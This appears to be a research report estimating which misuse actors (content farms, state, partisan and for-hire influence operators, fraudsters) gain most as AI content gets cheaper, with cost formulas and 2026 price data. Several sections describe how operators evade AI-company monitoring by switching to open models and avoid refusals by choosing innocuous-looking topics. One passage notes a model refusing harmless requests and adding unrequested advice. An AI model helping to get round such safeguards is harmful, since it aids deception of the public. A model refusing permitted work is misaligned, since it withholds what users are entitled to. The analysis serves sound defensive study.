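# Which misuse actors gain most as AI-generated content gets cheaper

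## Decide who the actors are and what counts as a gain

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, audio or video from a written request. Over the past few years it has made many kinds of content cheaper to produce, including content used to manipulate people, such as invented news stories, comments from fictitious citizens, cloned voices of politicians and pictures of events that never took place. Such manipulation is much older than AI, but operators used to pay writers, translators and designers for it. One person with a language model (a program that generates text) can now do much of that work.

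When content gets cheaper, operators who spend most of their money making it save a larger share of their budget than those who spend most of it getting content seen. Operators also have different goals, such as earning a little from each view or swaying an election. An estimate of who gains most has to start with a list of actors and a definition of gain, because a different definition can reverse the ranking.

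### Four kinds of actor

A content farm publishes in bulk to earn money from advertising, platform payments or the sale of its audience. *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026), by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes more than 750 Facebook pages that published almost a million posts in two years for Belgian and Dutch readers. The Vietnamese company BeeUp appears to run many of them.

A state actor is a government body, a state media outlet or a contractor serving a government's aims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts banned from using the company's Claude models, including that of a Russian-speaking coordinator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station.

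A partisan actor manipulates on behalf of a cause or party without state direction. One person in rural Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories in favour of the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work.

An influence-for-hire firm runs influence operations for clients, whatever their politics. Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that switched political sides depending on who was paying.

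States, partisans and for-hire firms all run influence operations, meaning covert or deceptive efforts to shape what a target audience believes or does. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same definition and adds that it applies regardless of who sends the message or whether the message is true. A true story counts if fictitious citizens spread it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also classifies campaigns by whether the people behind them hide their identity or intentions.

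Where an actor's money comes from is a better test of what kind of actor it is than the subject of its posts. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes at least 500 Facebook pages, with a combined 2.8 million followers, and 39 websites posing as American news outlets. The posts attack Muslims and immigrants and look like partisan propaganda, but their purpose is to send readers to pages that carry Google advertising. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Hate for profit* (2026) found a similar business in Sri Lanka, with anti-migrant messages for a British audience. Sorting these networks by topic would credit partisans with a gain that went to content farms. Some operators still fall into both groups. Anthropic caught one in Kenya who used the same template for political posts and for retail brands.

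Fraudsters need separate treatment because their income comes from victims. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) sorted media reports from January 2023 to March 2024 by the goal of the misuse. Opinion manipulation made up 27% of cases, making money from products and services 21%, and scams and fraud 18%. These shares reflect what journalists noticed, and the money-making group also includes the sale of sexual deepfakes, so they do not measure the size of each trade, but they do show that fraud is too common to leave out. In one case, scammers used AI to impersonate a finance worker's colleagues on a video call, and the worker transferred $25 million. A fraudster can make that much from one victim without needing a large audience.

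Content farming and scamming overlap when scammers need to build an audience first. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, working with CNN, documented networks that attracted followers on X with anti-Muslim posts and then steered them towards fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes. Building the audience has the same costs as running a content farm, so the estimate should count that part as content farming, but not the theft.

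### Who has something to lose

Cheap content is worth less to somebody who could go to prison for publishing it. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied this through 55 interviews with 72 participants, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, around the national elections that both held in 2024. They compared five types of actor:

- nation-states, which they observed only in Taiwan
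- political campaigns, more active in information operations in India
- troll groups, networks of mostly anonymous accounts that coordinate their posts
- influencers, who post under a real name or a steady pseudonym
- content farms

This list sorts actors partly by how they appear online, so it doesn't fully match a list sorted by who pays. A troll group might serve a government, a party or a client. For-hire firms have no entry of their own, although the interviews include many examples of people selling influence, such as the influencers that campaigns hire and the content farms they pay for posts.

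Daepp and colleagues found that legal and reputational risk restrains actors with lasting identities. An Indian influencer became more careful about facts after an arrest. The founder of an AI startup began putting a visible watermark on synthetic videos after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal. The owner of a popular Instagram page said that a reputation for shady work would end the commissions. Actors with disposable identities face much less of this risk. A content farm can delete old posts, rename an account and sell it, and a troll group abroad has little to fear from local election law. Indian fact-checkers saw use of a voice-cloning service drop when it introduced a fee of $1 a month. The sum was trivial, but paying it tied each user to an identifiable account, which suggests that the risk of being identified deterred users more than the price.

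The evidence is stronger for the first half of this finding than for the second. The researchers interviewed creators only in India and saw nation-states at work only in Taiwan, so their account of state operators comes from people who track those operators. Most of their interviewees were experts or elites. Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) support the general point in a wider study, *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*. They conducted 93 interviews across Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, and concluded that local political, economic and social conditions shape the adoption of AI propaganda more than its technical capacities do.

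Daepp and colleagues argue that social risk explains the scarcity of political deepfakes in 2024 better than quality, cost and distribution do, which is a serious objection to any estimate that looks only at cost. But they also found AI useful for less risky work, such as rewording one message hundreds of ways or translating it. A sensible estimate would therefore count legal and reputational risk as well as the money spent on publishing. Cheaper models do not reduce that risk, which is large for a known influencer or a registered party and close to zero for an anonymous page run from another continent.

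### Five meanings of gain

"Gain" can mean at least five things: money saved, more output, more reach, more income or influence, and the entry of actors who could not have operated before.

Which of two actors gains more can depend on whether gain is measured in money saved or in added output. In an invented example, a content farm spends $50,000 a year, 80% of it on generation, and a state operation spends $10 million a year, 20% of it on generation. If the price of generation falls by 90% and each keeps its output constant, the farm saves $36,000 and the state saves $1.8 million. If each keeps its budget constant instead, the farm multiplies its output by about 3.6 and the state by about 1.2.

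Reach is a separate matter, since most published content finds hardly any readers. The usual measure of it for influence operations is Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020), which sorts operations into six categories. In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it reaches either one community on several platforms or several communities on one platform. In Category Three, it reaches several communities on several platforms. An operation enters Category Four when mainstream media amplify its content, and Category Five when celebrities, candidates or other prominent people do. It enters Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence.

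Anthropic applied the scale to most of its cases, and the ratings bear little relation to volume. It placed LKM's 8,913 articles in Category Two and the Central African radio operation, with one coordinator at the keyboard, in Category Four. Anthropic sees operations while they are still being built, and it says it stopped LKM before the network could build a real audience, so LKM's low reach is partly the result of an early ban. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, founded the radio station in 2017. AI gave the station cheaper scripts, but most of its reach already existed, and an analyst has to subtract that reach to find what AI added.

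A rating on the scale can reflect where content appeared without showing how many people watched it. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it reported no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Nimmo's definition also requires the content to reach several communities. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but is a poor fit for those that don't need wide exposure, such as an operator using AI to build relationships with a few people. The scale is also of little use for assessing content farms, which want views and don't care who repeats the story.

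The actors ultimately want income or influence. Farms and for-hire firms measure their gain in money, while states and partisans want to change beliefs, votes or policies. There is no agreed way to convert one kind of gain into the other, and better data will not provide one. Claiming that farms gain "more" than states in this sense therefore requires an explicit money value for a changed mind.

Entry is the one gain that goes to newcomers. Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that cheaper text would attract more actors and a wider range of them, give an advantage to propagandists-for-hire who automate, and make campaigns easier to scale. By then, a researcher had already adapted a freely available model to the style of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and posted more than 30,000 generated messages there. A medical student had also sent machine-written comments to a public consultation on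 Idaho's health programme, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that such capabilities are now within reach of small organisations and individuals with ordinary hardware. The lone Bangladeshi operator was probably a newcomer, since a budget that small would not have paid for a newsroom. Newcomers start from zero output, so percentage growth is meaningless and a count of new operations is a better measure. They can also make established actors worse off, because everybody competes for the same attention.

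### Two rules for the estimate

The factors of 3.6 and 1.2 come from a short calculation. Take an operator with a fixed budget whose posts cost *c* each. A share *s* of that, the generation share, pays for making the post, including the time a person spends checking it. The rest pays for distribution: accounts, domains, advertising, audience building and the replacement of what platforms remove. If the price of generation falls by a fraction *f*, only the first part shrinks, and a post now costs *c*(1 − *sf*). The same budget buys more posts by the factor

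1 / (1 − *sf*).

With *f* = 0.9, a generation share of 0.8 gives 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6. A share of 0.2 gives 1/(1 − 0.18), or about 1.2.

Even free generation could not multiply output by more than 1/(1 − *s*), which is 5 for the first operator and 1.25 for the second. Later price falls also have less effect. After the first 90% fall, generation makes up only 29% of the first operator's costs, so a second 90% fall multiplies output by only about 1.35. Anybody forecasting the effect of next year's cheaper models therefore needs the current generation share, because a share from 2022 will give far too large an answer.

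The formula assumes that each post needs as much distribution as before and that the price of distribution stays the same. Operators will gain more than it predicts if they can get more out of each account by posting more often, and less if their accounts disappear faster as volume rises.

An actor who earns by the view works under a different constraint, since a profitable post pays for the next one and the starting budget matters less. Such a post is worth making when its expected views, multiplied by the payout rate (income per thousand views), exceed its cost. The break-even point is

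break-even views = 1,000 × cost per post / payout rate.

At an illustrative payout of $2 per thousand views, a post that costs $10 needs 5,000 views to break even, and a post that costs $1 needs 500. Break-even views are proportional to total cost, so distribution costs limit how far they fall, just as they limit output. If $8 of the original $10 went on generation, a 90% fall in its price cuts the total cost to $2.80 and the break-even point to 1,400 views.

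| Generation share | Output on a fixed budget, generation 90% cheaper | Output on a fixed budget, generation free | Break-even views for a post that used to cost $10, generation 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 5 times | 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2,750 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.25 times | 4,100 |

A lower threshold lets farms cover subjects that nobody could afford to cover before. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) argues that people would consume a vast range of very specialised content, most of which goes unmade because each audience is too small to justify the expense. Invented gossip about Flemish and Dutch celebrities, written in Vietnam, looks like an example. How much a farm's output grows depends on how many subjects have an audience between the old threshold and the new one, and that number could be far larger than any factor in the table. But the rule takes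 expected views as given. When many farms move into the same subject, each post gets fewer views, so even the lower threshold becomes harder to reach.

States and partisans mostly fall under the fixed-budget rule and content farms under the break-even rule. A for-hire firm works to a client's budget, so the fixed-budget rule describes what the client's money can buy, but the firm may charge the old price and keep the savings.

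## Work out what one usable piece of content costs

Both of those rules depend on how much cheaper a post has become, and the price of the language model is only part of its cost. Somebody still has to write the request, read the output and reject unusable posts. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), by Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), combines these costs in a short formula for social media posts. Its prices are out of date, but the method still works with current ones.

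### A formula for a post that a person checks

Musser compares two ways of making a post. Either a person writes it, or a language model drafts it and a person reads the draft, perhaps edits it lightly, and approves or rejects it. The comparison needs five quantities:

- *w*, the worker's hourly wage
- *L*, the number of posts a person can write in an hour
- *a*, the review speed-up, meaning how many times faster a person can request and check a draft than write a post
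- *p*, the usable rate, meaning the share of drafts that the operator can publish after light editing
- *IC*, the inference cost, meaning the price of running the language model to get one draft

A post written by a person costs *w*/*L*. A worker who only checks gets through *aL* drafts an hour, so each draft costs *w*/(*aL*) in wages plus *IC* for the machine. Since only a share *p* of drafts is usable, the operator pays for 1/*p* drafts per published post. The language model saves money when

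(*w*/(*aL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*.

If the machine costs almost nothing, this reduces to *p* > 1/*a*. For example, if a worker checks drafts six times as fast as they write, the operator saves money when more than one draft in six is usable.

### What Musser put in and what came out

The wages come from press reports on Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake social media accounts, advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 at the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022 an apparently related outfit, Cyber Front Z, offered an undercover reporter $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the agency's Twitter staff had to write five or six tweets an hour. Dividing wages by output gives a cost of $0.06 to $1.91 for a post written by a person, with a mean of $0.44.

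Inference cost ranged from $0.0006 to $0.024 a post. Musser assumed a post was 40 tokens long (AI companies charge for text by the token, which is a word or part of a word). The low end came from commercial price lists, and the high end accounted for operators who run a model less efficiently on their own computers.

The weakest input is the review speed-up. Musser had no data on propagandists, so he borrowed from studies of programmers using AI code completion, which suggested a range of 2 to 10. The usable rate also remained uncertain because it depends on the task and the worker. Someone who edits every draft heavily will raise the usable rate, *p*, and lower the speed-up, *a*.

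Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. On average, a language model began to save money when about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. When 75% were usable, the operator saved about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts (interval $430,000 to $9.4 million), or roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them. Operations from three countries each posted more than 10 million times on Twitter alone between 2018 and 2021.

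Almost all the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from the review speed-up, and most of the uncertainty about the saving comes from wages and writing speed. Inference cost barely affects either, even at 2023 prices. Musser's dollar figures depend heavily on Russian wages, so an operator that pays its writers five times as much will save about five times as much per post.

### Prices in late 2026

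**Text.** GPT-4, the best-known model in Musser's price range, cost $60 per million output tokens, or $0.0024 for a 40-token post. OpenAI's *Pricing* page still listed it at that price in September 2026. By October, according to the price tracker CostBench (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna cost $0.50 per million, or $0.00002 for the same post, 120 times less. The full cost is higher because operators also pay for the instructions they send and, with many newer models, for the text the model produces while reasoning. If a draft takes 200 tokens of instructions and 160 of output, it costs $0.0001.

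Prices for the most expensive models have not fallen like this. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens, so a 40-token post costs $0.002, nearly what it cost on GPT-4. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found the same split across the market. Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and the cheapest class of model halved in price every 1.1 years, but flagship prices showed no steady fall.

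A short post doesn't need the most capable model, so the price that matters to an operator is that of a fixed level of quality. The research group Epoch AI estimates that this price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Competition is part of the reason. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reported OpenAI's claim that a task costing a dollar on the leading models of a year earlier now cost about six cents on Luna.

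**Images.** In May 2025 Google charged $0.03 for an image from its Imagen 3 model. In October 2026 it charged between $0.034 and $0.134 for an image of about a million pixels, depending on the model, and half as much for bulk orders. Image prices have hardly changed, although the buyer now gets a newer model.

**Voice.** Google's latest speech models cost $0.0015 to $0.00225 for ten seconds, or roughly one cent a minute. Google will double both prices, and those of several text models, on 1 January 2027, so an analyst shouldn't assume that prices only fall.

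**Video.** Google charged $0.35 a second for Veo 2 in May 2025. By October 2026, its cheapest video model cost $0.05 a second at 720p, with sound, and its most expensive cost $0.40. Google's lowest price had therefore fallen to a seventh of its earlier level in 17 months, while its best model cost about as much as before. xAI charged $4.20 a minute, or $0.07 a second, for Grok Imagine 1.0, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. *AI Video Model Pricing (Aug 2026)* (2026), from the software vendor invideo, found a 17-fold spread in price per second between providers. Supply can also shrink, as when OpenAI announced in March that it would close its video service, Sora (Skila AI, 2026).

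The smallest operators may pay nothing for some of their content. Google gives developers a limited amount of free text and speech generation, but no free images or video.

### Running the formula again

The table applies Musser's formula to these prices, using Musser's midpoint wage of $5.47 an hour and assuming that three drafts in four are usable. For a short post, the checking cost is Musser's mean of $0.44 divided by a speed-up of 6. The checking times for the other formats are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this kind of work.

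| One draft | Price of generation | Cost of checking | Total per usable piece | Generation price as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short post, cheap model | $0.0001 | $0.073 (48 seconds) | $0.10 | 0.1% |
| 800-word article, cheap model | $0.0006 | $0.46 (5 minutes) | $0.61 | 0.1% |
| One minute of speech | $0.009 | $0.18 (2 minutes) | $0.26 | 5% |
| Image | $0.034 | $0.09 (1 minute) | $0.17 | 27% |
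| 8-second video, cheapest Google model | $0.40 | $0.09 (1 minute) | $0.65 | 81% |
| 8-second video, most expensive Google model | $3.20 | $0.09 (1 minute) | $4.39 | 97% |

The steep fall in model prices since 2023 has made little difference to the cost of short text. With *w*/*L* at $0.44, *a* at 6, *p* at 0.75 and *IC* at $0.01, a usable post costs (0.073 + 0.01)/0.75, or about $0.11, which is 75% less than the human price. Cutting *IC* to $0.0001 lowers the cost to just under $0.10, which is 78% less than the human price. Over 10 million posts, that hundredfold cut saves about $132,000, while removing the human check would save about $978,000.

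This also corrects the table in the previous section, which assumed that generation becomes 90% cheaper. For a short post that a person still checks, the formula allows a fall of at most about 90%, and only if the worker checks ten times as fast as they write, the top of Musser's range, and every draft from the language model is usable. With the more ordinary values above, the fall is 78%, and an operator with a generation share of 0.8 multiplies output by about 2.6 rather than 3.6. The correction is negligible for an operator with a generation share of 0.2.

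With video, most of the money goes on generation. If Google halved the price of its cheapest clip, the cost per usable clip would drop from $0.65 to $0.39. Dropping the human check would only cut it to $0.53. The usable rate also matters far more than it does for text, because every rejected clip has already cost $0.40 or more. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to video models, gives the example of a user who needs three attempts to get one usable clip. At that rate, the clips in the table would cost $1.47 and $9.87 per usable clip. That rate is only an illustration, and a farm that wants strange or funny clips may accept nearly everything. Some of the main models stop at eight seconds, so longer videos also need several clips and somebody to join them.

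Musser had no wage data for film-makers or designers, so the table shows the cost of video but not the savings. The savings could be large for an operator who used to hire a crew, but generated video is an extra expense for one who used to copy other people's clips for free.

### An estimate that leaves out the checking

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) compares the costs of producing news articles. A Chinese content service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so an operation buying ten a day would spend about $4,500 a month. Generating the same volume with Google's Gemini would cost $0.30. Using Llama 3, an open model that anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, would cost $9 on a rented computer. Some smaller open models would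 run on a computer the operator already owns, at almost no cost.

On these figures, a human article costs 15,000 times as much as a generated one, but the comparison is uneven. The $15 pays for a finished article, including the writer's judgement and the service's profit, while the $0.30 pays for 300 drafts that nobody has read. If a checker on Musser's midpoint wage spends five minutes on each draft and rejects one in four, the monthly bill rises to about $182. That is still 96% below the human price, so Williams and colleagues are right that the saving is large, but the human articles are then about 25 times as expensive rather than 15,000.

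The gap is wider than for short posts because an article that takes an hour or two to write takes minutes to read, whereas a one-line comment takes almost as long to judge as to type. If that holds generally, operators who publish articles gain more from AI than those who post comments, provided their language model is about as reliable at both. Musser warns that a model good enough for tweets could still struggle with longer pieces.

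### Can operators stop checking?

Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which suggests that some operators already post drafts without reading them. Musser also thought that full automation could work for campaigns meant only to distract people, since the quality of each post hardly matters. At 2023 prices, an operator who stopped using people altogether would recover $1,000 of up-front spending on software or staff training after about 2,330 posts.

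Operators can also have another language model do the checking. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, four small language models wrote 11,520 replies to threads on a Reddit debating forum, in the voices of eight invented political characters. One of the four then marked every reply for style, tone, political stance and refusals, making ten judgements on each without human help. If each judgement uses 500 tokens of input and 100 of output, ten would cost about $0.001 at GPT-6 Luna's prices, compared with $0.073 for a human check. A usable post would cost less than a fifth of a cent, 99.7% less than one written by a person.

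That figure is reliable only if the machine's approval is as good as a person's, and the study did not compare the two. The machine's marks cover whether a reply sounds like its character, not whether its local facts are right. Human readers may help most with local facts. Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 people in Britain to say whether posts and articles came from a person or a machine. On average, participants took the machine's work for human 53% and 48% of the time in two tests about members of parliament, but 44% of the time in a test about a changed date for London elections.

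Mistakes also harm an anonymous page far less than a registered party or a known influencer. The operators with the least to lose can therefore keep all the remaining savings on text, while more exposed ones have to keep paying people to check it. This difference will probably outlast any difference in access to good models, since the models are cheap for everybody.

### What monitoring by AI companies adds to the cost

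An AI company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts. Musser accounted for this by adding to the formula the chance λ that the company catches the operator on any one output and the penalty *P* for being caught. The penalty is the cost of the worker's time to set up again, which Musser put at half an hour to two hours of wages, or $6.84 on average. Rejected drafts can give an operator away as easily as published ones, so the risk of being caught adds λ*P*/*p* to the expected cost of each usable post.

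With the values used above and a usable rate of 75%, a 1% chance of detection per output adds about $0.09 to a post, nearly doubling its cost. At a little under 4%, the model no longer saves the operator money over human writers. Musser's average for this break-even rate is also 4%, with an interval of 0.9% to 12%, and a 10% rate removed the incentive to use a monitored model in almost every combination of inputs. In a plain-language companion piece, CSET acknowledges that detecting one output in ten would be extremely hard in practice.

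Monitoring loses most of its deterrent effect once an open model is available. The company can't impose a cost greater than the extra expense of using the open model, because the operator would switch to it. Musser calculates that an open model 90% as good as the monitored one caps the imposed cost below $250,000 over 10 million posts, as long as more than half the drafts from both are usable. A detection rate of roughly 0.2% is enough to reach that cap, and better detection doesn't raise the cost further.

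Another of Musser's results doesn't fit with this one. It puts the cap at $740,000 for usable rates of 75% and 70%, but the cap should be lower in that case because the open model is 93% as good. Musser's formula and average inputs give about $96,000 there, and about $200,000 for two models near the 50% limit, so the $250,000 figure, about 2.5 cents a post, looks like the sound one.

Small operators have less reason to switch to an open model. Musser estimates that adapting one for $600 pays off only after about 130,000 posts, if the monitored model is equally good and its provider detects 0.1% of outputs. The Bangladeshi operator who made 1,500 headlines with Claude was far below that volume. This may be one reason AI companies keep catching small operations on their own services, so their reports probably under-represent the big ones. An open model that works without adaptation would lower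 the threshold.

### What refusals add

Language models also refuse some requests. The best recent evidence on how often they refuse to write state propaganda comes from *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026). Its claims come from media outlets and accounts tied to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, and are limited to harmful ones that fact-checks have not found to be true. Each week it tests whether language models will write social media content promoting 50 new claims, with four wordings of the request for each claim. A response counts as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse.

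In July 2026, compliance rates among 17 models ranged from 9.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for a small model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's three current models fell between 44% and 54%. Size did not explain the differences. Mistral's smallest model, with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), complied 87.9% of the time.

These rates limit *p* in the formula. Suppose that three in four of the compliant drafts are usable and that a worker spends as long on a refusal as on a draft. A model that complies 9% of the time then has a usable rate of about 7%, and the operator would do better to hire writers. At 49%, the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, the saving falls from 78% to 55%. At 88% it is still 75%. Refusals would reduce the saving by at most this much, because a refusal takes seconds to recognise and software can discard it. But refused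 requests also give the company more chances to notice the account, so refusals and monitoring work better together than either does alone.

Quelle and colleagues tested only English and four kinds of wording, and they expect compliance to be higher in many other languages. Another language model scored compliance, and its labels matched human labels 92.3% of the time. The scores also don't separate resistance to propaganda from a general reluctance to write about politics. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70% of requests to promote harmless facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism. Three of the four Chinese models complied far less often with requests to promote well-documented criticism of China than with requests to promote harmless facts.

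Older models refused less often on a different test. Williams and colleagues sent 2,200 requests for British election disinformation to 13 models released between 2019 and 2024, and only three explicitly refused more than 10% of requests in any category. These requests were milder than the claims in InfoOps Bench, and many looked harmless on their own, so the two results don't show how much refusal has increased. They do suggest that an operator can avoid many refusals by choosing ordinary-looking topics.

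Refusals therefore affect some actors more than others. The stricter commercial models will often refuse a state operation that wants a particular false claim about a war. A content farm that wants celebrity gossip or recipes should get very few refusals, judging by how often models from companies other than Anthropic complied with requests for harmless political claims (88% to 100%).

For short political text, small open models seem close enough to commercial ones that an operator can switch to them at little cost to avoid a commercial service's restrictions. Williams and colleagues found that readers mistook the output of several small open models for human writing about as often as that of much larger commercial ones. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* found that the description of the character affected the replies more than the choice of model did. In 2023, Musser had to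 assume that an open model would be 90% as good as a commercial one. If the true figure is now higher, the most that monitoring can cost an operator is even lower. Video is different because an operator who leaves a commercial service has to supply much more computing power, and generation already makes up most of the cost.

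## Estimate a content farm's costs and income

A content farm can keep most of what it saves on generation, but the effect on its profits depends on its other costs and its income.

### What a farm pays for

The smallest farms are run by one person. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who ran Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers that aimed anti-Muslim videos at British viewers. He said he earned around $1,500 a month from one page. He made images with Grok and Google's Whisk, copied protest footage from TikTok and Twitter, and had paid other creators to teach him the trade.

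Suppose a page like this publishes ten generated images a day. At $0.034 an image, with three in four usable, the images cost about $14 a month. The operator's time costs far more, at $875 for 160 hours a month at Musser's midpoint wage of $5.47 an hour. An operator who draws no wage still gives up roughly that sum. Checking the images at a minute each takes about seven of those hours, and the rest go to finding subjects, posting and looking after accounts. Generation and checking together make up about 6% of the total cost, so making both free would raise output by only 6% under the fixed-budget rule. Ten short video clips a day from Google's cheapest model would cost $160 a month and raise that share to 19%, so this operator could still gain from cheaper video.

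A website also needs a domain, hosting and publishing software. In 2024 the technology news outlet 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 for an automated news site, which published 53 articles in one day. Where a person stays involved, labour costs much more than text. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes one writer producing more than 50 stories a day for Quartz, a business news site. In an eight-hour day, that leaves under ten minutes a story, or about $0.87 at Musser's wage, while the machine's draft costs a fraction of a cent. Quartz is an established title rather than a content farm, so its labour per article is probably near the top of the range for farms.

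The remaining cost is getting people to look. Some farms buy advertising for their pages and others buy whole websites that already have readers.

### Where the money comes from

Website farms earn most of their income from programmatic advertising, in which automated systems place ads on pages without anybody choosing the site. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sources, describes a site, News 24, that made up a story that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. The story carried ads for Expedia, AT&T and other large brands.

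Farms on social media depend on platform payments. Meta's invitation-only Content Monetisation programme pays according to views, plays and engagement, and YouTube gives channel owners a share of advertising income.

A farm can also sell its audience. Daepp and colleagues described pages that are renamed and then pass to new owners. Other farms rent their audience out. Caleb Chan, founder of the video company Virelox, said on X that clients such as the AI startup Cluely paid his network up to 95% less per thousand views than ordinary social media ads cost. If that is true, a farm that rents out its audience earns much less per view than ad prices would suggest.

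The fourth source of income is teaching. Tang and Wikström, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, describe a growing industry of middlemen who show others how to profit from AI content, and *Pakistan lags in AI readiness, but surges in 'slop' content* (Bari, 2025) reports on creators who sell such courses. Course fees do not depend on views, but students pay more readily if the teacher looks rich. An analyst should therefore discount any earnings figure from anyone selling a course.

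### Payout rates and the viewer's country

Neither Meta nor YouTube publishes its payout rate per thousand views for each country. The rate varies with the format, the viewer and the advertisers bidding that week, so outsiders can only estimate it roughly from reported earnings and views.

| Case | Platform | Reported income | Views | Implied payout per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan-based creator of AI Holocaust images | Meta and others | $20,000 in total (own claim) | 1.2 billion in four months (own claim) | about $0.02, if both figures cover the same period |
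| Britain Today | Facebook | $1,500 a month (own claim) | not known by month | $1.50 at 1 million views a month, $0.15 at 10 million |
| Ghost-creator political channels | YouTube | tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars a month (a reporter's estimate of what such views can earn) | about 9 million a month | roughly $1 to $11 or more |

The BBC, which found the first of these creators, could not verify any creator's earnings. The last row assumes that 45 million views accumulated over five months. Even if each row is off by a factor of several, the differences between rows are a reason not to apply one payout rate to every farm. A million views of a photograph on Facebook may bring in less than $20, while a million views of a long YouTube video could bring in thousands.

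None of these cases isolates the effect of the viewer's country, but there is an economic reason to expect one. Advertisers bid more to reach people who have more to spend, while a farm's costs depend on local wages. In an invented example, a post takes ten minutes of work. An hour of work costs $2 in a low-wage country and $20 in a rich one, and a thousand views earn $0.20 in the low-wage country and $2 in the rich one. A farm in either country needs about 1,670 views per post to break even with a local audience, but the low-wage farm needs only about 167 with a rich-country audience.

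Operators choose audiences as if the gap is real. Vietnamese pages target the Dutch and Belgians, Cambodian ones target Americans, and Pakistani and Sri Lankan ones target the British. Some operators also choose by age. The Sri Lankan operator discussed below targets older British people because he thinks they dislike immigrants, according to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026).

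Language barriers used to protect rich-country audiences from some of this, and AI has weakened that protection. The man behind Britain Today said his English was poor and that he had not looked at the videos' content. The Bureau doubted that he had missed so many visual clues, but a person who cannot write an English script can clearly now publish one. It is less clear how much fluency matters, since the Sri Lankan pages wrote "fallow" for "follow" and still drew millions of views.

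### The accounts of three operations

There is enough evidence to roughly estimate the costs and income of three content farms. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism mapped the Sri Lankan network in November 2025. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, exposed the ghost creators, paid actors who front political videos on YouTube. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, investigated Brown Brothers Media, which buys struggling news sites and fills them with AI articles.

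| | Sri Lankan network | Ghost creators | Brown Brothers Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders counted | 89 pages and 39 groups, 1.6 million followers and members, 45 million views for the ten most viewed posts | about a dozen linked channels, 45 million views, 90,000 comments | many thousands of AI articles a month |
| What the operator claims | $300,000 earned | 97 anchors, editors and scriptwriters | 50 million page views a month, more than 25 editors and writers |
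| Known price or purchase | 56 pages bought Facebook advertising | $26 a video offered to actors | bought existing news sites |

**The Sri Lankan network.** The $300,000 figure is a claim by Geeth Sooriyapura, whom investigators placed at the centre of the network, reported in the Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. The best available check is a comparison with Britain Today, the Pakistani page. The 89 Sri Lankan pages together had 1.47 million followers, 7.7 times as many as Britain Today. If income rises in line with followers, they would earn about $11,500 a month and take 26 months to reach $300,000. But the operators created or repurposed most of the pages between April and September 2025, and Meta launched the payment programme only in October 2024.

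So the claim probably includes income from earlier pages or course fees, or it is inflated. Sooriyapura ran a paid academy that taught people to earn money from Facebook, and his students ran some of the pages, so part of the income would have gone to them. The comparison is weak because it relies on another operator's unverified claim and because follower counts are a poor guide to views. Even so, it is enough to reject $300,000 as an estimate of these pages' annual income from platform payments.

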